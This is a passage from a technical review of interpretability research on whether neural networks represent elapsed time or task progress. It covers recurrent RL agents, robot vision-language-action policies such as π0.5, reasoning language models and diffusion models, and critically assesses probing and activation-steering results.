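Results from untrained networks suggest that a recurrent network has much of what it needs for timing before it learns anything. Deverett and colleagues tested this in an agent by fixing an LSTM's weights at random values while training the layers before and after it. The agent learned to reproduce intervals as well as one whose LSTM was trained, so the random LSTM must have produced activity that changed over time in a way the other layers could use.

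*Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj, 2025) reports an apparent exception. Agents in a three-dimensional maze had to classify intervals as short or long, and those with frozen random networks failed to learn the task. But agents with trainable LSTMs also failed, so freezing the weights may not have been the problem.

Kabir and colleagues' own design, which did learn the maze, has a hand-built clock. Some of the clock's units respond to an input, and their activity then decays at different rates. A second layer, also with fixed weights, combines them into units that peak one after another, with increasingly long gaps between peaks. Agents with this clock learned at about the same speed whether the intervals lasted 30 to 48 steps or 300 to 480. LSTM agents could learn simpler versions of the task, but their learning speed depended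 on the length of the intervals. Units resembling time cells appeared in LSTM agents, simple recurrent agents and agents with the built-in clock.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, give a simple account of where such units can come from. Their agent has to pick the longest of three stimuli, with a delay after each of the first two. In place of an LSTM, it uses a *state-space model*, a kind of recurrent network whose units, in this version, do not influence one another. The state of each unit is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. During a delay, the arrow changes according to

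h(t + 1) = λ · h(t).

If λ has a magnitude of 1, the arrow turns by the same angle at every step and keeps its length. The unit's recorded activity is the arrow's horizontal position. Suppose an arrow turns anticlockwise by 6° per step during a 30-step delay. If it starts pointing right, its horizontal position falls from 1 to −1, and the unit looks like a ramping cell. If it starts pointing down and turns at the same rate, its horizontal position rises from 0 to 1 at step 15 and returns to 0, so the unit looks like a time cell.

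In the trained agents, 21.0% of units were time cells and 61.8% were ramping cells. Most of this structure existed before training, when the network already had a sequence of time cells. Lu and colleagues set the initial values of λ with a formula called HiPPO, which gives the units a range of rotation speeds suited to summarising past inputs. The agent mostly learned how to use this existing timing structure. Training changed the λ values by only about 0.09 of their original size, compared with 1.15 in a network that started with random values. The connections into and out of the units changed by about 1.0 and 2.2 times their original size.

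But agents without that clock did almost as well. Lu and colleagues tried several sets of starting values and counted how many of the delay's 30 steps had at least one active unit peaking. A high count means the time cells cover most of the delay.

| Starting values | Accuracy after training | Steps covered before training | Steps covered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPPO | 88.1% | 13.7 | 13.5 |
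| Random | 86.9% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Decay without rotation | 86.8% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Evenly spaced rotation speeds | 65.6% | 21.0 | 8.5 |

Agents with random starting values reached 86.9% accuracy with almost no sequence of time cells, so they must have compared the durations in another way. Agents that started with evenly spaced rotation speeds had the most complete sequence before training but the lowest accuracy afterwards. The number of time cells in a network is evidently a poor predictor of how well it can judge durations.

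The built-in clock mattered more when the rest of the network could not adapt. Lu and colleagues froze both the λ values and the connections into the units, and trained only the layers that read from the units. Accuracy was 50.4% with HiPPO values and 34.1% with random ones, where chance was 33.3%. Deverett and colleagues' frozen random LSTM had done much better on its own task, perhaps because the layers that fed into it could still learn. When Lu and colleagues lengthened the delay far beyond the 30 steps used in training, retraining only the output layers restored some accuracy in the HiPPO agents but not in the agents with random starting values.

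Lesions had a different effect in these agents than in Lin and colleagues' LSTMs. The units do not influence one another, so removing one leaves the others unchanged, much as silencing does. Lu and colleagues could remove about 20 of the 50 units with little effect if they began with the fastest oscillators. When they began with the slowest units, which include the time and ramping cells, accuracy dropped immediately. This suggests that the agent relied on slowly changing units, but it does not show that the time cells in particular were important. When they removed one unit at a time, the two that mattered most were not part of the time-cell sequence.

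Lu and colleagues also trained a state-space agent on a task that separates lap count from elapsed time. The agent receives a signal that it is running and a landmark at the end of each lap, and it must respond once to each landmark. Laps last between 10 and 60 running steps and can include up to two pauses, so elapsed time is a poor predictor of the number of laps. A linear classifier identified the current lap almost perfectly from the hidden state at one fixed step, when all episodes had lasted equally long.

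The agent could have solved this task without a count, because it only had to react to each landmark as it appeared. The count may be present because every landmark leaves a lasting trace in units whose activity barely decays. Running the same classifier on an untrained network with the same starting values could show how much training contributed.

### From small agents to large models

The networks in these studies have between 8 and 512 recurrent units, and each learns one task or a few closely related ones, with trials of at most several hundred steps. The studies are most useful as counterexamples. If nearly every unit in an untrained network passes the test for a time cell, passing that test does not prove learning in a larger network either. We cannot infer from these experiments how common time signals are in large models or how they work.

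One obstacle is that most large models are transformers. The untrained LSTMs had time cells because an LSTM's hidden state keeps changing from one step to the next, even without new input. A transformer instead works from a stored record of its inputs, which often includes their positions. An untrained transformer might provide more or less information about time than an untrained LSTM, so researchers need to measure that baseline separately.

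Richer environments bring another difficulty, as Lin and colleagues found when they let their agent move. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent agents in a much larger, open-ended foraging world. Linear decoders improved over training and could predict an agent's position from its hidden state with better than chance accuracy, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The decoders may have reached that far partly because an agent cannot move far in a few steps, so its current position constrains its earlier and later ones. A decoder for elapsed time in such an agent would have to outperform one given only the agent's position.

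Lin and colleagues trace ramping cells to the value estimate. Robot policies trained only by imitation never estimate value, so the result may not apply to them.

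## Reading task progress from robot policies

The robot policy π0.5 learned by imitation and has no value estimate, yet Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted from its activations how much of an episode remained, with an R² of 0.95. They used VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate or pulling a book from a shelf. Each task has 500 demonstrations with varied objects and instructions.

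π0.5 has three parts. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens. An 18-layer language model called Gemma processes these tokens together with the instruction and the arm's position, and a smaller network, the *action expert*, produces the movements. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer to predict τ, the fraction of the demonstration still to come. The readings were best in the early layers of the vision encoder and the first few layers of Gemma. At Gemma's layer 0, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of about 0.06.

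Progress probes transfer unevenly between tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on every possible set of one to nine of the ten tasks and tested each probe on the rest. The average R² rose from 0.05 with one training task to 0.37 with three, then levelled off. The best sets reached 0.85, but picking them after seeing the test scores overstates how well the method works. At every set size, some sets scored below zero. The policy had been fine-tuned on all ten tasks, so the test tasks were new to the probe but not to the policy.

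### What robot training adds

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the origin of the signal in two ways. In their abstract, they say that it is present in PaliGemma before any training on robot data. PaliGemma is the image-and-text model, consisting of the vision encoder and Gemma, on which π0.5 is built. In the body of the paper, they credit large-scale robot pretraining with establishing the signal. Both statements come from a comparison of four models:

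- PaliGemma, which has seen only images and text
- base π0.5, after pretraining on a large collection of robot data
- π0, a related policy, after fine-tuning on VLABench
- π0.5 after fine-tuning on VLABench

The researchers could decode task progress, τ, from PaliGemma and all three robot policies. Decoding worked clearly better on the robot policies than on PaliGemma, and about equally well across the three. So PaliGemma already has a usable signal, robot pretraining strengthens it, and fine-tuning on the test tasks adds little. The claim that robot pretraining establishes the signal is consistent with this if "establishing" means strengthening.

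A follow-up paper, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), measured this difference on successful episodes in which the policy itself controlled the robot. R² was 0.83 for fine-tuned π0.5 and 0.69 for PaliGemma, which correspond to typical errors of 0.12 and 0.16. Most of what the probe can predict is therefore available without robot training. Some of it may not depend on training at all, but neither comparison included an untrained model, which Lin and colleagues' results with untrained networks show is an important baseline.

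The follow-up also includes Robometer, a model that learned to estimate progress from robot videos. A probe on its activations reached 0.63, or 0.76 after further training on VLABench episodes. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that learning to predict actions, rather than just watching robots, improves the signal. That is plausible, but Robometer also differs from π0.5 in size and training data.

These results cover only one family of policies. π0 and π0.5 both build on PaliGemma, so their agreement is not independent evidence. All the R² values come from simulation. The follow-up adds six tasks on a real arm, again with π0.5, but uses them to test a failure detector built on the probe.

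### What a single image can show

π0.5 receives only the current images, the arm's position and the instruction, so the signal cannot be a count of elapsed steps. The probe's output is closer to the average τ of the training frames that resemble the present one. In VLABench this average is informative because most tasks consist of one main action. If the fruit is in the gripper and close to the plate, the episode is nearly over.

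The same probe would work poorly on the cube task, where its reading would be about the same after every placement and would not change during a pause.

The differences between layers also suggest that the probe is picking up a visual signal. It works best near the point where the image enters the network, and less well in the middle of Gemma. If the policy calculated its progress to choose an action, one would expect the probe to work better in deeper layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because deeper layers could encode progress in a form that a linear probe misses.

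It is less clear which part of the image the probe relies on. In the demonstrations, the arm and the objects move together, so the probe could be tracking either. An experimenter could test this by putting the fruit on the plate before the episode starts. The probe's output would then start near 0 if it tracks the objects and near 1 if it tracks the arm.

### Changing the instruction

Strong decodability requires the reading to change correctly when the task changes. When Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the images the same but changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", the layer-0 reading hardly changed.

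The probe's design makes this result almost inevitable, because its input is the average over all tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan et al., 2026) reports that π0.5's input has 768 image tokens and only about 20 text tokens. A different noun therefore changes roughly one token in 800, and at layer 0 the network has had little chance to spread that change to the other tokens.

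Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a new probe at layer 10, adding examples with changed instructions, all labelled τ = 1 (no progress). The training also compared the probe's readings under the original and changed instructions at each step, and penalised the probe unless they differed by a margin that grew during the episode. The new probe's reading stayed near 1 when the instruction was wrong and fell during the episode when it was right. But its R² on ordinary episodes was only 0.33, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.24, compared with 0.29 for always guessing the average. The same training failed in layers 0 to 4 and began to work around layers 5 and 6, presumably because the network has by then combined the instruction with the image.

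Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but it does not meet their own definition, which requires the probe to handle the changed input without retraining. The labels also leave it unclear what the probe learned. It could combine a reading of τ with a signal that the instruction does not match what the arm is doing. Bhardwaj and colleagues regard the result as partial evidence that the signal is more than time, but a pure time signal plus a mismatch signal would pass the same test.

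The policy mostly ignored the changed instruction, still reaching for the original fruit in all ten episodes of the fruit task. When the researchers kept the instruction but swapped the named fruit with another object, the policy picked up the named fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes. The layer-0 reading did not respond to the instruction either, so it was a reasonable guide to what the robot would do.

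*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found a similar gap between what π0.5 encodes and what it does. A probe on its late layers could identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the prompt told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 97% of 30 episodes. The prompt mattered more when the scene did not make the task obvious. On one set of such tasks, an empty prompt reduced π0.5's success rate from 93% to 6%.

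### Editing the reading

To test whether they could steer the policy through its progress signal, Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the layer-0 activations in recorded demonstrations so that the progress reading moved forward by 0.2, or a fifth of the episode. If the policy used this signal, the probes on later layers should have shown the same jump, and the robot's actions should have resembled the demonstrator's actions a fifth of an episode later. But the readings from layer 1 onwards did not change, and the robot's actions, sampled five times for each of five demonstrations, remained far from the demonstrator's later actions.

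The readings could stay unchanged even if the network did not erase the edit, because each layer's probe has its own weights. An edit along the layer-0 probe's direction affects the layer-1 reading only to the extent that the two probes' directions overlap. With 2,048 numbers per layer, many directions can predict τ on ordinary data, so the directions of two separately trained probes may overlap very little.

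The result for the actions is also unsurprising if the signal is visual. The right action a fifth of an episode later depends on where the arm and the fruit will be, and one number cannot specify that. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that a physical quantity represented inside a robot policy influences the next action, which changes the world and therefore the next value of the quantity. An edit to a recorded frame leaves out this feedback.

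### What policies keep from earlier frames

π0.5 has no past frames to use, but some other VLAs do. Octo-Small, the main policy in Liao and Cao's audit, receives the current frame and the one before it. With two frames, a policy can tell which way the gripper is moving, but it cannot measure a five-second pause, because both frames soon look the same.

Liao and Cao had found almost no information in the stored past frame that the current frame lacked. To see whether the past frame affected the robot's actions, they took 250 pairs of consecutive frames from a real-robot dataset. They replaced the earlier frame's activations with activations from another episode and measured how much the predicted action changed, after subtracting random variation.

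| Layer of the replacement | Change in action, current frame intact | Change in action, current frame black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At layer 0, the replacement changed the action substantially even when the current frame was intact, and blacking out the current frame increased the effect by only about a third. These results support a weaker claim than Liao and Cao's conclusion that the policy uses the past only as a fallback when the current frame is missing. The small effect at layer 6 could mean that the policy has stopped depending on the past by then, as they interpret it, or that earlier layers have already copied the relevant information from the past frame.

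Another policy, CronusVLA, carries a summary of each past frame into the network that produces its actions. The past frames influenced its actions less when the current frame was black (0.036) than when it was intact (0.050). As in Octo-Small, the past frames contained no measurable information that the current frame lacked.

Liao and Cao attribute this redundancy to the training data. Demonstrators' actions depend almost entirely on what is currently in view, and only 3 of the 250 pairs showed any sign of an object becoming hidden in the later frame. A policy trained to imitate them therefore gains little from storing anything else. The larger Octo-Base relied on its past frame about a third as much as Octo-Small did.

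These probes may have missed a more abstract record. That matters little for the Octo models, which cannot accumulate such a record over more than two frames, but it is a more serious gap for CronusVLA.

### Task phases without labels

A *sparse autoencoder* can reveal quantities that nobody thought to label, whereas a linear probe finds only the quantity it was trained to predict. The autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of directions, called *features*, and approximately rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that this is useful because a policy represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several quantities, which the autoencoder is meant to separate. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at what the robot is doing when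 the feature is active.

Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on two datasets, LIBERO (simulated) and DROID (real robots). Several features followed the stages of a task:

| Feature | Dataset | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and place | LIBERO | At each grasp and each placement, so twice for one object and four times for two |
| Transport | LIBERO | While the arm carries an object, increasing as it nears the goal |
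| Task completion | LIBERO | As the gripper nears the goal, mostly with the last object |
| Stage change | DROID | At transitions between stages, including 16 times in a task with eight bottles |
| Home position | LIBERO | Only in the first 20 steps of an episode |

Swann and colleagues link the transport feature to the distance from the goal and the home-position feature to the arm's usual starting pose. Both could be mistaken for timing units, because the first looks like a ramping cell and the second looks like a time cell for the start of the episode. The stage-change feature comes on again for every bottle, so it marks events but does not count them. The task-completion feature is the closest to overall progress, but it too could be computed from a single image, since the first object is already visible in its place when the robot moves the second.

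Features like these seem to be rare. Swann and colleagues used a classifier to separate general features from memorised ones, which respond to particular scenes or episodes. In one layer of Gemma, it labelled only 32 of 2,044 features as general for LIBERO and 104 of 2,046 for DROID. But the classifier is more likely to label a feature as general if it switches on several times per episode, and it labelled the home-position feature as memorised even though that feature appears in 73% of episodes. The published LIBERO formula would give a similar feature that switched on exactly once in every episode only a 37% probability of being general. The classifier is therefore likely to miss features that mark a single point in a task, such as its midpoint.

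Swann and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a vision encoder that was not trained on robot data. In the episode they show, its features did not switch on and off with events such as grasps, so they conclude that the event features emerge during robot training. This result is compatible with the PaliGemma results, because a linear probe can combine many gradual visual changes into an estimate of τ even if no single feature marks an event.

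Some features indicate a lack of progress. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a policy that also acts on the current observation. One feature rose when the robot got stuck next to an object and stayed high while it remained there. Of the 30 episodes in which this feature was most active, 29 failed. The policy has no memory, so the feature can indicate that the robot is stuck but not for how long. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a feature that is instead strong when a robot completes a subtask and weaker in a class of failed episodes.

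Swann and colleagues had more success with steering than Bhardwaj and colleagues. When they strengthened a feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up. When they strengthened the transport feature, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal. Each effect appeared in all three tasks they tried. The robot behaved as if it were at a different stage of the task, although the transport feature might simply direct the arm towards the goal. Many other features that seemed equally easy to interpret had weak or unpredictable effects.

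The strength of the edit probably matters. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed features in proportion to their current activity, so a feature that was off stayed off. Edits to single features in π0.5's PaliGemma layers had almost no effect, while edits to the action expert made the robot fail with nearly every score-based method of choosing features. Swann and colleagues instead added a fixed amount to every token, from the tenth step until the end of the episode. Since π0.5 tolerates many small edits to its PaliGemma layers, the failure of Bhardwaj and colleagues' edit at layer 0 is weak evidence about progress in particular.

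Replacing the activations altogether has a much larger effect. Grant and colleagues recorded the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and copied the recording, step by step, into a run of another task. Across 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the recorded movements 99.6% of the time. With a real arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. These activations specify where the arm should go, but the recording also supplied the timing, so the experiment does not show whether the policy tracks its own progress. Copying activations from a later point in the same episode would test more directly whether they encode the stage of the task.

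## Reading progress from language models

A language model that writes text is also a policy. At each step, it observes the prompt and everything written so far, and its action is to add one token. One special token ends the episode. *Reasoning models* write out a long chain of working, called a *trace*, before they answer, so at each step of the trace they either continue it or close it.

Position encodings make it harder to tell whether a time signal in a language model is spontaneous. A transformer combines information from different tokens through *attention*, in which each token's list of numbers draws on the lists of other tokens. Attention alone is largely blind to order, so developers usually supply the positions as well, for example by adding a position code to each token. The number of tokens so far is therefore close to being an input, like the time stamps in Zhang and An's policy.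 A probe that recovers it tells us little about what the model learned. (It also tells us little about wall-clock time, since the seconds per token depend on the hardware.)

The fraction of the trace that is complete is a better target, because it depends on a total length that the model isn't given. But position can still predict it well. Suppose half of a model's traces are 1,000 tokens long and half are 3,000. At token 500, the model is either 50% or 17% of the way through. After token 1,000, only the long traces are left, so position gives the exact fraction. A probe that uses only position would be off by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%.

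Developers can also train a model to control the length of its output. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for correct answers that also met a length stated in the prompt. A length signal inside that model would not be spontaneous, because the model was trained to control length.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced one counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, from its inputs to its effect on the output. They studied how the model breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so its input gives neither the number of characters in a line nor the width. Token positions are not enough to determine the character count, because tokens differ in length and the count restarts with every line.

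In one of their examples, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the word would fit. The model reaches this decision in four steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to get the character count.
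2. It estimates the line width from the earlier lines.
3. Attention compares the count with the width, which gives the characters remaining.
4. It compares the characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to write.

A linear probe on the activations after the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a curve lying almost entirely within six dimensions, rather than a line along a single direction. Ten sparse features cover this curve, and each responds to a range of counts, much as a time cell responds to a range of moments.

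They then tested whether the model uses this curve. Deleting the six dimensions did serious damage to the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a second test, they left the text alone and changed the apparent count at the end of the "aluminum" line, by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another:

edited activation = activation − average(true count) + average(new count).

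This changed whether the model inserted a line break. It is a clear case of steerability because the right behaviour at every count is known in advance.

Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes before they had worked out the mechanism. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The completed fraction of a trace also mixes a position and a total. A model could have the information to calculate that fraction without representing it.

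T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing on openly available models, without the interventions. The probe's R² reached 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Model size did not explain the differences in behaviour. GPT-2 XL correctly predicted 19.7% of line breaks and the smaller Pythia-410m 63.8%, a difference T-Tech attributes to the training data. All the lines in this test were wrapped at 150 characters, so the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to 150, and a probe could not distinguish between them. Gurnee and colleagues had varied the line width from 15 to 150 characters.

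### How far through a reasoning trace

Earlier lines of a text show how wide its lines are, but nothing in a reasoning trace shows how long the trace will be. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal how far along a trace is. They collected one trace for each of about 25,000 maths problems from three small models, divided every trace into ten equal parts, and used a linear probe to predict which tenth a token came from. One version of the probe received only the current token's activations, while another also received the activations of the last two tokens before the reply began, which might contain an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

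The second version was not consistently better. The table shows the first version's results at the middle of the three layers tested, where it was most accurate on traces of ordinary length. The probes were trained only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, longer traces | Average error, up to 16,000 tokens | Average error, longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
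| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% | 1.6 tenths | 3.0 tenths |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% | 1.4 tenths | 1.6 tenths |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 1.1 tenths | 2.0 tenths |

Always choosing the fifth tenth would be right 10% of the time, with an average error of 2.5 tenths. All three probes beat this on ordinary traces, but on long ones the DeepScaleR probe had a larger error than the constant guess.

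A probe that relied on position would fail on long traces in this way. In the training data, token 14,000 occurs only in traces of 14,000 to 16,000 tokens, so it is always at least 87% of the way through, but in a trace of 28,000 tokens it is only halfway. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that their labels can partly reflect token position and expected length, and that the result is not conclusive evidence that the models track their progress in solving the problem.

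They also compared the probes on new maths problems with a simple formula, which divides the current position by the average trace length in that dataset. On traces of ordinary length, the best of six probes was off by 15.7 percentage points for DeepScaleR and 19.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, while the formula was off by 18.5 and 23.7. The best probe's advantage is small, and choosing that probe after seeing the scores exaggerates it.

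The long traces are more informative because the formula is inaccurate on them. For Qwen3-4B, the best probe was off by 13.7 points and the formula by 36.7. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were 15.0 and 22.2. A probe that read only position could hardly have done so well, so these two models' activations probably reflect something about the trace's content. However, these results come from only 40 and 30 long traces, and for DeepScaleR the best probe was no better than the formula.

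Some of the error is unavoidable because the model samples its words at random, so the length of its output is not fixed until it stops. To measure this, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut traces off at 3,000 points per model and generated eight continuations from each. The fractions implied by the eight lengths differed from their average by 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by about 6 for the other two models. The probes' errors are several times larger, so the text written so far determines the remaining length much more precisely than the probes can predict it.

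The same paper contains an extreme case of length predicting progress. On a set of logic puzzles, a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained to report its own progress was off by 24.2 points. Dividing the position by the median trace length for each type of puzzle gave estimates that were off by 0.8 points. The formula can only be that accurate if nearly all traces for a given type had the same length.

### Little foresight at the start

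If a model represents the length of its trace in advance, its activations at the first few tokens should predict that length. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks, from maths to general knowledge. They used small nonlinear networks to probe Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, the probes predicted trace length poorly.

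Two tasks looked like exceptions. In one of them, Parity, the model must decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The predictions were good, but the model works through the sequence one digit at a time, so a longer sequence means a longer trace, and the probe could have just read the length of the input. The predictions failed on a third task, Cycle, which removes this shortcut. In Cycle, the model receives a list of links and must decide whether a path connects two points, and the length of its trace depends on the length of the path.

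On tasks that need several explicit steps, probes predicted the answers no better than the lengths. In Parity, a probe's probability for the correct answer stayed near 50% until the count was almost complete, then jumped to 97%. On general-knowledge questions, probes could often guess the answer from the first few tokens, but less accurately than the model could when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly plan one step at a time.

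This is compatible with the progress probes, which were most certain near the beginning and end of a trace. A trace might open by restating the problem and close by stating a result, and a probe can detect both without estimating the total length. Xu and colleagues tested length predictions only at the start, so a model might still form an estimate partway through. Their results are still evidence against a countdown that runs from the first token.

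### Making a model finish sooner

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar probes, arguing that reasoning models keep an internal estimate of their progress and use it to control how long they reason. They studied two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations to predict the fraction of the reasoning trace completed, using five traces for each of 30 problems per dataset. The probe worked with several differently worded prompts and for traces of different lengths.

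To test whether the models use this signal, the researchers replaced h with h + αθ at every step, which raises the progress reading. Larger values of α gave shorter traces, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues' edit to π0.5 did not change behaviour. On one problem about seating people around a table, the unedited 32-billion-parameter model was still rechecking its work after 2,048 tokens, while the edited model finished its trace in 806 tokens with the correct answer.

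The edit helped most when the model had few tokens to work with. These are the larger model's results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Token limit | Correct, unedited | Correct, α = 100 | Wrong, unedited | Wrong, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36 | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 154 | 201 | 2 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 278 | 284 | 2 | 12 |

Eisenstadt and colleagues say the gains came without an increase in the error rate. In these counts, however, the share of answers that were wrong rose from about 1% to 6% at 1,024 tokens and from under 1% to 4% at 2,048. At the highest limit, asking the model to be concise produced more correct answers (316) than the edit did.

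The result is hard to interpret because the edit is made at the last layer. This layer was chosen so that each edit would affect only the next token and leave the stored activations of earlier tokens unchanged. After this layer, the model only multiplies the activation h by a fixed matrix W to score every possible next token. Adding αθ to h changes these scores from Wh to Wh + αWθ. Apart from any rescaling before the multiplication, the edit therefore raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount at every step.

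θ points towards activations typical of late tokens, so the bonuses probably go to words common near the end of a trace, and the penalties to words like "wait". A model with this bias would stop sooner even if it had no estimate of its progress. A useful control would be to apply the same fixed bonuses directly to the scores. If that shortened the traces just as much, the experiment would show only that the model stops sooner when words common near the end become more likely.

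Other edits that have nothing to do with progress also change the length of a trace. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) averaged activations over whole traces of more than 1,000 tokens and subtracted the average over traces of fewer than 100. Averaging over whole traces removes most of the information about how far along each token was. Yet adding the resulting direction lengthened the reasoning of three models, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning and made it less accurate. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports similar control with a direction built from long and short versions of the reasoning for a single example. Such directions may capture only a terse or hesitant style.

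In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a signal that looks more like a clock. They found that activations in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen trace a curve that makes exactly one turn over a whole reasoning chain. Removing the attention heads that contributed most to this pattern made the output longer, and changing the speed of the turn changed the output's length. But when they replaced the natural curve with an artificial one of constant speed, the reasoning collapsed. They take this as a sign that the same activations also carry information about numbers, in which case editing the curve affects more than progress.

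The shape of the curve is also weak evidence for a clock. Activations that drift smoothly over a text tend to form smooth arcs when plotted along their main directions of variation. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, warn that text length mechanically alters the statistics of such paths, and that comparisons are misleading unless researchers correct for it.

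### Clocks in diffusion models

*Diffusion models* generate all parts of an output together by removing noise over many steps. For images, developers normally tell the network which step it is on. Chávez (2026), in *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models*, argues that they need not, because the noisy image already contains this information. A training image is a mixture,

x = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise,

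where a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. Let C be the average squared pixel value of the clean image, and let the noise have an average square of 1. In a large image, the average square of the mixture is then close to

H = aC + (1 − a), so a = (1 − H) / (1 − C).

For example, if C = 0.25 and H = 0.7, then a = 0.4. The method fails when C = 1, because adding noise then leaves H unchanged. Chávez suggests that a network could still use small regions of the image, since a patch of clear sky and a patch of leaves have different values of C. His proof does not fully cover this case, because it assumes that C is the same for every image, and a network given one noisy patch would have to estimate both C and a.

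He also trained networks of two designs on faces and on small photographs without giving them the step number. Their images were about as good as those of the standard versions, and better on some measures. These networks evidently did not need the step number, although the experiment doesn't show whether they calculated it internally.

Diffusion language models use masks instead of noise. The model starts with the prompt followed by a number of mask tokens, such as 64. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, and the program reveals some of these predictions and leaves the other positions masked, until no masks remain. In training, the model learns to fill in texts with a random fraction of their tokens masked. It does not receive the step number or the fraction of tokens masked as input.

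In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tried to read the unmasked fraction, u = 1 − (masks left / response length), from the activations of two such models, LLaDA and Dream. If 48 of 64 masks remain, u is 0.25. Their main probe was a five-layer neural network that took the activations of a single token as input. Its R² stayed above 0.5 in every layer of LLaDA, and Dream showed a similar pattern. Linear probes worked well in the early and middle layers, but in the last layers they did no better than always guessing the average.

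Anyone can compute this fraction by counting the masks in the input. A single token's activations do not contain it at first, so attention must have brought it there from the other positions. This is a simple operation, because attention computes weighted averages, and an even average over all positions reflects the share that are masks. An untrained model might also pass this test, just as untrained recurrent networks passed Lin and colleagues' test for time cells.

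The editing experiments resemble Gurnee and colleagues' swap. Rulli and colleagues averaged the activations at each stage of unmasking, then subtracted the average for the current stage and added the average for another. Near the end of the network, in layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream, edits towards a later stage consistently made the models more confident in their top predictions and reduced their *entropy*, meaning they spread probability over fewer words. Edits towards an earlier stage did the opposite. Random edits of the same size had weaker effects and did not show this pattern.

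Edits to early layers had little effect, because the later layers corrected them. After an edit at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probe readings in later layers drifted back towards their normal values, except when the target was extreme, such as a fully unmasked text. The masks were still in place, so the later layers could probably recompute the fraction from them.

The late edits are less specific than they appear. A model with more of the text available should be more confident, so average activations at late and early stages will differ in confidence as well as in u. Adding that difference close to the output may raise confidence directly, without changing an estimate of u that the model uses. This explanation is consistent with edits having the strongest effects in the final layers, where u was hardest to read from individual tokens.

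Steering Dream to the fully unmasked stage reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 68.8% to 23.1%, while LLaDA lost at most 3.3 points on the same problems. Dream often wrote end-of-text tokens near the start of its response and then filled the rest with them. Rulli and colleagues infer that the signal is mixed up with information about which words are likely at each stage. *Overclocking* has the same difficulty, since an edit may favour the words of a late stage without changing any estimate of progress.

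### Position, expected length and work completed

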